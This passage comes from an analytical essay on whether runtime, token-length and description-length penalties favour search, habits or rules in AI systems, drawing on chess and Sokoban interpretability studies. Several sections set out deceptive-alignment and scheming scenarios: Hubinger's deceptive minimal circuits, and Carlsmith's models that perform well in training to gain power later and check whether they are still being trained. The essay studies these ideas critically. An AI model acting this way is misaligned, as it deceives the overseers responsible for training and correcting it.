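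A runtime limit restricts how much a search can contribute. A search that tries options at random has to evaluate about 2ˣ of them to contribute x bits, so 20 bits take about a million evaluations, and a limit of 1,000 evaluations caps the contribution at about 10 bits. With 1,000 situations, building that smaller search leaves 500 bits for stored responses, or half a bit per situation. The total is 10.5 bits per situation, still more than ten times what stored responses achieve alone. A tight limit works well in a narrow job, where storage was already the better choice, and less well in a varied one.

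Memory further weakens the effect of a runtime penalty. Hubinger and colleagues note that a program that can save intermediate results has more time to complete a computation than one that must finish before each output. For example, a complaints agent limited to 1,000 steps per decision could spread a 10,000-step search over ten decisions if it could store its progress.

### Small circuits that learn

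The most extreme charge for runtime would select the smallest or shallowest Boolean circuit that performs the task. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Hubinger and colleagues speculated that a circuit of minimal size or depth could not be a mesa-optimizer.

The conjecture drew on Christiano's (2018) question, in *Open question*, of whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain a "daemon", a part that pursues its own goals. It seems that it couldn't, because gates that serve another goal are wasted, and a circuit without them would be smaller. But Christiano saw an obstacle to proving this, because if the daemon is sufficiently obfuscated, no efficient procedure can turn the circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem. A proof would therefore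 have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to construct it.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) argued that the smallest circuit could be deceptive, meaning that it behaves well during training because this helps it to be selected, and then behaves harmfully in other circumstances. The argument starts from a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for all of them has to learn. Given a task, this circuit first finds a good policy and then runs it. Hubinger then supposes that the circuit finds a deceptive policy on one of the tasks.

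Hubinger then merges the set into a single large task that begins by assigning one of the original tasks at random. A circuit has the same average score on the merged task as on the original set, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given score is the same for both. The smallest circuit for the merged task therefore learns, and it will run a deceptive policy when it receives the bad task.

One commenter asked why the smallest circuit would need to learn, when it could contain the best policy for each task and select the right one. Hubinger replied that storage grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure stays the same size. If each stored policy took 1,000 gates and a learning procedure took a million, learning would use fewer gates once there were more than 1,000 tasks. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of any curve in a huge family of bowl-shaped curves. Following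 the slope downhill seems hard to beat, even with a table of answers, partly because finding the right entry in the table also takes computation.

The exchange also showed that circuit size measures more than speed. A stored table adds gates whether or not the current decision uses them, so a charge on size covers storage as well as computation. In the complaints-agent example, such a charge would help stored policies less than a charge on steps would.

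Hubinger wrote about deception, but as another commenter pointed out, the proof uses no property of it. The argument still works if one replaces "deceptive" with "breaks the rule against unauthorised refunds". If the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks learns its policies, and one of those policies breaks the rule, then the smallest circuit for the merged task breaks the rule in some situation. The proof doesn't establish that such a set of tasks exists, but it identifies a gap in the safeguard, because a procedure that finds policies quickly may find slow policies, or simple ones that ignore the rule. Hubinger called the missing step "forwarding the guarantee", meaning that a program selected for speed would itself have to select for speed, and left it as an open problem.

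### Average, worst case and depth

Discussions of speed priors in 2022 focused more on what the charge should measure, such as a program's average runtime or its longest. Suppose an agent recalls a response in 99 of every 100 decisions, taking 100 steps each time, and searches in the other, taking 10,000 steps. Its average is 199 steps. At 0.05 bits per step, a charge on average runtime is only about five bits higher for this agent than for one that never searches. That could matter a great deal for safety, because a single search may be enough to find a way around a rule.

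A limit of 1,000 steps on the longest decision would exclude the occasional search but still allow unnecessary computation in easy cases. An agent that needs 100 steps to answer a routine complaint could use 900 more for something else without exceeding the limit. A charge on the average number of steps discourages this, because routine complaints make up most of the total.

The charge can also apply either to total computation or to depth, the number of operations that have to happen one after another. A complete search over four steps with ten actions at each simulates 11,110 steps and makes 9,999 comparisons to find the best result. With enough parallel hardware, it needs only four rounds of simulation and 14 rounds of comparison, because each round of comparison halves the number of candidates. A filter that tests proposals one at a time could take longer, since if it rejects nine in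 ten, it needs an average of ten rounds of proposing and ten of checking. A charge on depth would then favour the search, while a charge on total computation would strongly favour the filter.

### The speed cost of scheming

Most of the alignment debate in 2022 and 2023 was about whether a charge for runtime would discourage deception. Suppose one complaints agent stores the goal its developers intended, such as serving customers within the company's rules. Another stores a simpler goal that conflicts with the intended one, and at each decision works out that it should serve customers well for now to avoid being retrained. The second agent's goal takes fewer bits to describe, but its extra reasoning adds runtime.

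If the deceptive agent's goal takes 30 fewer bits to describe, but its extra reasoning adds 500 steps to a 10,000-step decision, a linear charge favours the honest agent once it exceeds 0.06 bits per step. Levin's logarithmic charge adds only 0.07 bits for the extra reasoning, so it favours the deceptive agent.

A third agent could store both the intended goal and its own, plus a quick test of whether it is still in training. It would avoid most of the reasoning. But it would need more bits and a few more steps than the honest agent, so it would lose whether the charge is for description length or runtime, though perhaps by very little.

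Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes the extra work in more detail. Carlsmith calls a model scheming if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model has to reason from its distant goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and keep checking whether the time has come to act on that goal. If it also tries to undermine its developers in the meantime, it has to plan this and avoid getting caught.

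Carlsmith roughly estimated how much computation a network would spend on deciding to do well in training. He imagined a network that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and spends at least ten of them on this decision, or about 0.1 per cent of its computation. He then supposed that representing a more complicated goal, such as honesty, would take at most a millionth of the network's trillion parameters, or 0.0001 per cent. He guessed that saving the computation would matter more than saving the parameters, but warned that both effects could be negligible compared with other influences on training, such as when the developers stop.

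The two percentages are in different units, so comparing them requires a conversion rate. A millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters, so ten sequential steps outweigh them only if each step counts for more than 100,000 parameters. Carlsmith's estimate gives no independent reason to expect that rate. He also acknowledged that the estimate might not apply to models that can reason in parallel with their other work or remember an earlier conclusion.

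A strong enough runtime penalty might work but be impractical. According to *Distillation of "How Likely Is Deceptive Alignment?"*, a summary of Hubinger's 2022 essay, deceptive models are slower than honest ones, but models trained to use less computation would not perform well enough to compete. Carlsmith likewise noted that some ways of putting models under time pressure are close to using less capable models.

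These arguments support constraints less than they might seem to. The honest agent saves time because it pursues the trained goal directly, without deriving it from another goal. An honest agent whose goal is an outcome, such as satisfied customers, saves the same time. The arguments therefore favour direct goals over indirect ones, whether the direct goal is a constraint or an outcome.

A charge for runtime applies when the outcome an agent pursues conflicts with the rule. An agent that avoids unauthorised refunds only to protect its score has to predict whether anyone will review each case. The answer can change between cases, so the agent can't store and reuse it. An agent with a constraint against unauthorised refunds doesn't need that prediction, although it still has to check for authorisation. But if reviewers catch every unauthorised refund during training, the score-seeking agent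 can store "never do it" and skip the prediction too.

In a footnote, Carlsmith raises the possibility that once a model has cached the conclusion that it should do well in training, further training might fix that conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it. In the refund example, the habit would then be close to a constraint, since the agent would no longer have a score to consult. For this to happen, training would have to remove the unused goal, whereas a runtime charge only gives the agent a reason not to compute with it.

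### Habits without a charge for runtime

Habits can also appear in a learner that is not penalized for runtime. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) built an artificial agent called MDL-C (minimum description length control) that develops habits because of a penalty on description length. They later published the work as *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*.

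The agent has two neural networks with the same structure and the same inputs. The default network suggests a probability for each action. The control network can change these probabilities, and the agent acts on the result. Training maximizes

expected reward − w × [L(default) + L(control | default)]

where w sets the weight of the penalty. L(default) is the description length of the default network's policy. The researchers approximate it by adding noise to the network's connections and rewarding the network for tolerating more of it, because noisy connections can carry less information. L(control | default) is the number of extra bits needed to describe the control network's policy to someone who already knows the default. If the default network gives turning left a probability of 90 per cent, a control network that is certain to turn left adds only 0.15 bits. One that is certain to turn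 right adds 3.3.

This penalty favours a default network that learns frequent behaviour and leaves exceptions to the control network. In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent should go to, and it indicated one more often than the other. The default network learned to ignore the cue and head for the more frequent destination. The complete agent reached both destinations, but when the researchers disabled the control network, it always went to the more frequent one. The commuter who forgets her errand and drives straight home makes the same mistake.

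The agent also reproduced the Stroop effect, in which people find it hard to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names another colour. The default network learned to read the word and ignore both the colour and the instruction. The two networks disagreed most when the agent had to name an ink colour that conflicted with the word, and its simulated reaction times were longest in roughly the same cases.

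In a version of the two-step task, some settings produced a control network that chose like a planner and a default network that chose like a model-free learner. Most of the settings the researchers tried produced a mixture, as experiments with people do. After long training in which an action earned rewards, the agent was also slower to give it up once the rewards no longer depended on it, because the default network had learned the action and choosing differently now incurred a penalty.

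Forming a habit did not save computation, because both networks run at every time step. An agent with a habit does as much computation as one without, and about twice as much as an agent with a single network of the same size. Moskovitz and colleagues also argue that a compressed policy helps an agent generalize, rather than treating simplicity as something limited resources force on the brain. In a simulated grid, an agent trained with the penalty found the shortest paths to new goals after fewer attempts than an agent with the same structure trained without it.

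This result differs from the 400-bit example, in which a penalty on description length favoured search, because the default network doesn't have to handle every case. The two complaints programs handle every case equally well, whereas the default network saves bits by ignoring the cue and getting the rarer destination wrong, an error the control network corrects. A penalty on length can therefore favour search when a short program has to produce the whole of a complicated behaviour, and a crude habit when the program only has to be right most of the time. So finding a habit in a trained system is not, by itself, evidence that the system was under pressure to save computation.

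Habits in MDL-C also differ from constraints because the control network can override them. It always determines the final action, and it can depart from a habit whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty for doing so. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced this penalty relative to reward in a task that involved weighing several pieces of information. The agent then stopped using a shortcut based on a single piece, although the default network still favored it. An action constraint, by contrast, has to block an action that the planner has already found to be worthwhile.

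## Does training charge a neural network for the computation it uses?

Most training does not penalize a neural network for its internal computation, but developers now often penalize a language model for the tokens it writes before it answers. Formal speed priors penalize every step a program takes. In a real network, an extra step may carry no penalty if it happens inside a single forward pass rather than in written reasoning.

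### The fixed cost of a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, through a fixed sequence of layers. Most language models need one forward pass for each token they write. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 61 layers and 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each token uses 49 billion of these parameters, which means roughly 49 billion multiplications, whether the model is adding a comma or deciding on a refund.

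The model selects which parameters to use, but each layer always sends a token through six of 384 specialised blocks. The computation grows with the length of the preceding text, but not with the difficulty of the decision.

If the complaints agent settles on a reply in the first 20 layers, it still runs the other 41, so training can't reward it for finishing early. A check for authorisation that fits into those 41 layers adds nothing to the running time. This weakens Carlsmith's argument that a scheming network is at a disadvantage because it uses ten or so steps to decide to do well in training. A network without those steps runs for just as long, so it has an advantage only if it uses the layers for something more useful.

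Training may penalize a network for the computation it uses, because a forward pass has limited capacity. If each layer performs one step, a calculation with 70 sequential steps does not fit into 61 layers. A calculation with many parallel parts can exceed the network's width, the amount of information each layer can hold. Parameters used to check a rule are also less available for predicting the next word. Depth therefore works like a hard limit on runtime, while competition for parameters is closer to a penalty on description length.

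Developers often add a penalty called weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each update unless the data push them back up. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a later model, reports a setting of 0.1. The penalty depends on the size of the parameters, not on how many steps the network performs in sequence.

### What fits into a fixed number of layers

Suppose someone shuffles five cups and describes each move, and a model has to work out where every cup ends up. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems that a certain kind of fixed-depth circuit can solve. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that no such circuit can track the cups through arbitrarily long shuffles. If they are right, a transformer that answers in one pass will fail when the shuffle is long enough.

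That length may be very large. Two moves in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a network can combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand moves take 10 rounds and a million take 20. If each round needs three layers, a million moves fit into 61 layers, provided the network is wide enough. Other calculations seem to have no such shortcut. To find the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, for example, a model may have to work through the gates in order.

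Depth alone does not rule out outcome search either, because the complete four-step search described earlier could fit into 61 layers if enough of the work happened in parallel. But the network would have to simulate thousands of steps at once, so it would probably run out of width before depth.

A model can get around the depth limit by writing down intermediate results, a method known as chain of thought. Each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning give the 61-layer model up to 61,000 layers in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of reasoning tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, such as its square, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Their proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. The last layer can pass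 a result back to the first only through the chosen token, which conveys at most 17 bits because DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens.

Long serial calculations therefore tend to require written tokens, which developers can count and charge for.

### A price for each token

Reasoning models learn to write a chain of thought through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An early version of this method did not penalize the model for using more tokens. According to Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the reward for DeepSeek-R1 had one part for accuracy and one for format. The resulting model wrote long responses even to simple prompts.

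The simplest way to charge for length is

reward = success − λ × tokens

Success is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty per token. If λ is 0.0001, 2,000 more tokens add a penalty of 0.2, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. If they raise it from 60 to 75 per cent, training favours the shorter response.

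Suppose the complaints agent spends 50 tokens on each case checking whether anyone authorised a refund, which reduces its reward by 0.005. If the reward otherwise counts only satisfied customers, the check can only lower it, and training tends to remove the check. If training also deducts 1 for every unauthorised refund, the check raises the average reward as long as it prevents more than one such refund per 200 cases. With a deduction of 10, it needs to prevent only more than one per 2,000. Training can therefore remove a written check even when the reward includes the rule, if the agent would rarely break the rule during training without the check.

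The penalty applies only to tokens the model writes. If the agent can do the check inside a forward pass, it avoids writing the 50 tokens and still follows the rule. That should be easy for a rule like "never use the refund command", but it may not be possible when the agent has to compare several emails to decide whether a manager agreed. A shorter chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped following a rule.

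A penalty on tokens can also remove useful reasoning. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes models trained to reason before deciding, with a penalty on reasoning beyond a set length. Starting the penalty at 512 tokens roughly halved the reasoning's length but lowered accuracy to 52.9 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent without a penalty. However, about a third of the responses without a penalty failed to finish within 4,096 tokens, compared with about a tenth when the penalty started at 3,072.

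Accuracy fell on the problems that needed the most computation. When the penalty started at 2,048 tokens, the smallest model became 2.5 percentage points more accurate on examples it had previously handled in under 512 tokens, but 5.9 points less accurate on those that had taken 2,048 or more. The largest model already reasoned briefly, and its results did not clearly change.

### What developers say they charge

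Several developers reported in 2026 that they penalize reasoning tokens during training, but disclosed little about the size of the penalty. *DeepSeek-V4* describes three modes, trained with different length penalties and different limits on text length. It says the mode without a chain of thought gives responses based on "habits or simple rules". This phrase refers to quick answers, and the report offers no evidence that the mode follows action constraints rather than pursuing outcomes.

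*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives a formula. A user requests a level of reasoning effort, b, between 1 and 100, and training deducts

min(C, k(b) × tokens / L)

L is a reference length, and C is the largest possible deduction. The coefficient k(b) falls exponentially as the user requests more effort, so the same model learns to write more at higher effort.

The report motivates this with a simplified model in which each token carries a penalty, and it is best to keep reasoning until the next token would raise the chance of success by no more than that penalty. Suppose the first token raises the chance by 0.0004 and this gain shrinks exponentially, falling to about 37 per cent of its starting value after 2,000 tokens. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the best length is about 2,770 tokens, which gives a 60 per cent chance of success. Halving the penalty raises the best length to about 4,160 tokens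 and the chance to 70 per cent.

The cap matters for long responses. If C were 0.5 and the penalty per token were 0.0001, tokens after the first 5,000 would add no further penalty, even if the model used them to check a rule.

DeepSeek's results suggest that its training penalty is much smaller than 0.0001 per token at high effort. On MathArena Apex, a set of difficult mathematics problems, raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the average response from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and accuracy from 25.3 to 65.6 per cent. At 0.0001 per token, the additional 57,000 tokens would reduce the reward by 5.7. If a correct answer earns 1, the extra tokens increase the expected reward only if their average penalty is below about 0.000007 each, either because the rate is low or because the cap has taken effect. At 0.000007 per token, a 50-token check would reduce the reward by 0.00035, so it would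 be worthwhile if it prevented one penalised refund in about 3,000 cases. This is an inference from test results, since DeepSeek has not disclosed the values in the formula or the size of the reward for success.

Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, has 66 layers and uses 41 billion parameters for each token, according to Raschka. During reinforcement learning, its developers gave the model an instruction stating an effort level and adjusted the penalty per token to match. Raschka infers that the reward was success minus a penalty for each token, but the company has not published the formula or the penalty values.

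Some training examples carry no penalty for computation. Raschka reports that for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, about 2.5 per cent of the prompts in this kind of reinforcement learning used the lower-compute reasoning mode, with rewards adjusted for length.

### Budgets that make tokens free up to a point

A developer can also limit the total number of tokens without penalizing those below the limit. *Kimi K3* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, mentions in its abstract reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort. According to Raschka, for a simple problem with a checkable answer, a correct response gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, but any response over the token budget gets −1. When the budget is nearly used up, guessing is better than continuing, because a wrong answer within the budget gets a higher reward than a correct one that exceeds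 it.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts three problems into one prompt and limits the answers to 5,120 tokens in total. Training rewards each correct answer and does not penalize token use. But if the model uses too many tokens on one problem, it may not finish the next.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, work out what extra reasoning costs under such a budget. If it raises the chance of solving one of N problems by Δp, but prevents the model from finishing others that it would have solved with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected reward changes by

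(Δp − p₁ − p₂ − …) / N

With three problems, reasoning that makes one answer 15 percentage points more likely to be correct raises the expected average score by 0.05 if all three answers still fit. If the reasoning leaves no room for another answer that had a 60 per cent chance of being correct, the expected average falls by a net 0.15.

The cost of the complaints agent's 50-token check varies widely between these methods.

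| How training limits tokens | Cost of a 50-token check that does not affect success |
|---|---|
| No price, only a maximum length | Nothing, unless the check causes the response to be cut off |
| 0.0001 per token | 0.005 |
| 0.0001 per token, with a cap of 0.5 | 0.005 in a short response, nothing after 5,000 tokens |
| Kimi K3's budget | Nothing within the budget, but an average of 1.8 if the check takes a response with an 80 per cent chance of success over it |
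| Shared budget for three problems | Nothing if all three fit, but 0.2 if the check displaces an answer with a 60 per cent chance of success |

Even without a penalty for length, models trained with a shared budget learned to write less. In the second paper, Yang and colleagues set a limit of 8,000 tokens for three problems. Over 1,000 training steps, the larger of their two models reduced its average response from 6,867 to 5,034 tokens, while its accuracy reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509. The habit persisted when they gave the models one problem at a time, with no others sharing the budget. The models still wrote 22 to 24 per cent less than before training, and their average accuracy was slightly higher.

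The first paper claims that shared budgets are fundamentally better than per-token penalties, and that these penalties can make training collapse into short, incorrect answers. DeepSeek has used length penalties in released models, so collapse is not inevitable. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 40.0 to 33.3 per cent on one mathematics test and from 91.4 to 87.6 per cent on another, although the paper says that its method maintained or improved accuracy throughout.

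### More pressure on easy problems

Developers often relax the penalty on long responses when a model is struggling, so that it doesn't learn to give up. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) applies its penalty only as a response approaches the maximum length, and reduces it for correct answers to problems that the model rarely solves. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2.5, alternated between training with and without a token budget. As Raschka describes it, the budget applied to a problem only once the model's accuracy on that problem had passed a threshold. This method cut token use by 25 to 30 per cent with little change in test scores.

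GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, can have the same effect even when the penalty per token is constant. It compares several responses to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward and usually dividing by the spread. Suppose four responses are all correct, and two of them include the 50-token check. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the rewards differ by only 0.005, but after the division, the responses with the check score −1 and the others +1. Those are the same scores that two failed and two successful responses would get. A very small penalty can therefore still shape behaviour once a model answers correctly every time, although in practice other differences in length would usually hide a difference of 50 tokens.

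This could be a problem for rules that matter only in rare cases. Most complaints are routine, so the agent handles them well and the pressure to shorten its reasoning is strongest. An authorisation check makes no difference to most of these cases. If the agent stops checking in routine cases, it may not check when an unusual one arrives. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found that all eight models they compared checked their own work more at higher effort settings on a programming test, so checking varies with how much reasoning a model does.

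Developers can also reward models for taking fewer actions. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions with a limited number of calls to a search engine. Part of the reward for a correct answer depended on the share of the search budget left over, which is 0.8 after one search out of five. This part counted for more on questions that the model usually answered correctly. In one test, it raised the number of correct answers per search from 0.226 to 0.342, and accuracy from 34.8 to 37.5 per cent. Accuracy was only 35.4 per cent when this part of the reward had full weight on every question.

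A penalty of this kind would affect the complaints agent differently from a penalty on tokens. If each look-up in the case record counts toward a limit, a rule that needs almost no reasoning can still use a large share of that limit.

### Distilling reasoning into direct answers

Training can also shorten reasoning without penalizing the computation it uses. In distillation, one model learns to imitate another, or to imitate itself under different conditions. A developer can distil reasoning into direct answers by running a model with a long chain of thought on many problems, keeping only the answers, and training a model to give them immediately. If the original reasoning compared several courses of action, this replaces outcome search with a cached policy, as when engineers train a fast network to imitate a slow planner.

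Nvidia's training method for Nemotron 3 Ultra partly limits the computation the model can use. Raschka reports that the developers cut off chains of thought at random points but kept the final answers that the complete reasoning had reached. The model learns to produce each answer from incomplete reasoning, so its forward passes have to make up for the missing steps.

How well distillation works depends on the problem. In 2024, Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta trained models to answer directly, without the extra reasoning that several methods use. They kept much of the benefit of those methods but had little success with step-by-step mathematics. One reason may be the limits on depth, because a model can memorise the answers to particular problems or learn a short cut, but a long calculation without a short cut may not fit into the remaining passes.

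Neither distillation into direct answers nor supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, penalizes computation at runtime. The model learns to match the length of its examples. But if its teachers were trained with such a penalty, it can inherit the effects. According to Raschka, Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of Kimi K3, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task, and then distilled them into a single model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a final stage with more than 40 teachers. The student writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of a teacher. If a penalty on tokens has removed a written check from the teacher's responses, the student learns to leave it out too.

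Distillation also removes evidence about goals. A teacher model's reasoning might show whether the model refused an unauthorised refund to follow a rule or to protect its score, but the distilled training example contains only the complaint and the refusal.

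## Do networks with a fixed amount of computation search, or rely on stored preferences?

Some networks both search and rely on stored preferences in a single forward pass. The number of layers limits how much a network can compute before it answers, but researchers have found representations of future moves inside game-playing networks and shown that these affect which move the network chooses. They have also found stored preferences that override the result of the look-ahead.

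### Future moves inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program in which a neural network guides a separate search through many continuations from the current position. Training moves the probability that the network assigns to each move towards that move's share of the search's visits. The network is therefore a cached policy distilled from a search, like fast networks trained to imitate slow planners. Without the search, using one forward pass per move, the network has a rating of over 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

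A network could conceivably play that well by recognizing patterns in the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that the network also works out later moves. It has 15 layers and computes separate activations (internal numerical values) for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores at a square where a piece will land later. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles with a single winning move that the network found and a weaker version missed. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4.

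Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another to see whether the output changes. Jenner and colleagues changed a detail of the board that mattered to the strong network but hardly affected the weaker one. They ran the strong network on the changed board, then copied the activations of one square into a run on the original board. When they did this in layer 10 for the square of the player's second move, such as h4, the odds of the winning first move fell, on average by enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, would have reduced it only to 37 per cent.

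Probing means training a small separate program to read information from a network's activations. A probe predicted the player's best move after their first move and the opponent's reply with 92 per cent accuracy. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so this result is convincing mainly together with the patching.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. One number, out of about 1.5 million like it in the network, controls this transfer. When they set it to zero, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was large enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less.

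The study does not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and it used puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. The selection also favoured sacrifices, in which a player gives up a piece for a later gain. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply was to the same square as the first move, compared with 47 per cent before selection. The evidence for look-ahead was weaker in the other selected puzzles.

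*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used the same methods and found information about moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves. The probe was much less accurate for the seventh move than for nearer ones, but still more accurate than a probe on an untrained network. The results varied greatly with the type of position, and a component that was important in one type could matter little in another.

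Outcome search compares several lines of play rather than following just one. Cruz therefore examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line, and found that disturbing the squares of one line often led the network to choose the other. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into features, many of them recognizable, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". For each of the network's top two moves, they identified the 100 features that most affected the move's probability. The two sets overlapped by only 7 per cent on average, so the network seems to assess the two moves in parallel, which would suit a network with few layers. But two separate sets of rules of thumb could produce the same low overlap, so the result does not show how far ahead the network follows each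 move.

### Finding the winning move and rejecting it

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move favoured at each layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. Their method, an extension of the "logit lens", switches off the contributions of all later layers and passes what remains to the network's output stage. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the network's final output was a different move.

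They selected puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did, but also required the network to find the rest of the winning line once given the first move. This left 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Both sets consist of difficult puzzles, so these numbers do not measure how often the network forgets a winning move in ordinary games.

In 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network still favoured the winning move just before the last step of the last layer. This makes it less likely that a layer hit on the right move by luck, which could happen because the favourite changes a good deal from layer to layer. The network's look-ahead also worked much as it did in solved puzzles. Patching produced the same pattern with somewhat smaller effects, and a probe identified the player's second move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in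 solved puzzles.

The moves that replaced the winning ones were mostly cautious. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected "safety priors", meaning a bias towards cautious chess, such as protecting one's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. Using the scoring rules of an older chess program, they found that early and middle layers favoured attacking moves and that later layers gave more weight to defence.

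To test whether this caution caused the errors, researchers steered the network by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, which can strengthen or weaken a tendency. Weakening its response to the opponent's threats just before the last layer recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering solved 519 more and lost 129 that the network had previously solved. Random patterns helped much less.

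The experiment is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but 71.7 per cent may overstate its role. With steering, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the separate set of puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no solution for caution to override. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so a bolder network would solve more of them even if it hadn't already found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how the network implements its caution, and that they ran the causal tests on only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several.

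Lin and colleagues describe a similar error in the newer network. In one position, White's queen can deliver checkmate immediately, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Removing a white pawn that seemed irrelevant to the checkmate raised the probability of the winning move to 91.7 per cent, and switching off the feature that detects this pawn raised it to 90.6 per cent. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence. This is a single position, but they used a different method on a different network and also traced the error to defence.

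### Why caution did not save computation

Training did not penalize Leela for runtime, so its preference for safe moves is probably not a shortcut it learned to avoid searching. The network runs all 15 layers for every position, and training rewards its move choices only for closely matching the search. The override also comes after the look-ahead, too late to save any computation.

The network more likely learned caution because it usually helps. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers. The full network was rated 2,268, and the version without the last layer was rated 1,670. Under the standard rating formula, the full network would take about 97 per cent of the points in a match between them. The last layer therefore makes the network much stronger in ordinary play, even though it discards many winning sacrifices.

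Another possibility is that the training targets favoured caution even in these puzzles. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces those targets on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the winning move, which was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, training would have pushed the network towards the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues therefore count the override as an error when judged against the network's own training target. The network's second output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the winning move above the one after the network's chosen move in 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

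Leela's caution is therefore closer to a habit that serves an outcome than to a constraint on actions. Like the commuter who forgets her errand, the network defaults to a response that is usually right. It has no rule against sacrifices, and it solves many puzzles that require them.

Still, a constraint would also have to override a planner, and in Leela a single forward pass can contain both the look-ahead and a later step that rejects its result. A network could in principle reject a profitable unauthorised refund in the same way, but Leela's example is no reason to expect that training would produce this behaviour.

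In actual games, the separate search can correct the network's mistake, but the stored preference means that this takes more search. On forgotten puzzles, the program has to search more to find the winning move when it uses the network's full output than when it uses the version without the last layer. On puzzles that the network solves, the last layer helps the search.

### How model-free training can produce a planner

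Leela learned from the results of a search, which may explain why it looks ahead. Some networks learn to plan without such examples. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game by a model-free method.

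The term "model-free" can describe either how an agent learns or how it chooses. A table of action values is model-free in both senses, because the agent can only look up a number. A network with several layers can do further computation between seeing a game board and choosing a move. If predicting where a pushed box will end up earns more reward, training strengthens the connections that make the prediction. The agent can then choose by model-based control even though it learned by a model-free method.

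Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose. Their agent runs three layers three times before each move. They trained probes to read, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the probes' predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

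To find out whether these routes guided the agent, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then added activation patterns that marked the short route as unused and pointed towards the long one. With these patterns added in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed the box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random patterns of similar strength, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

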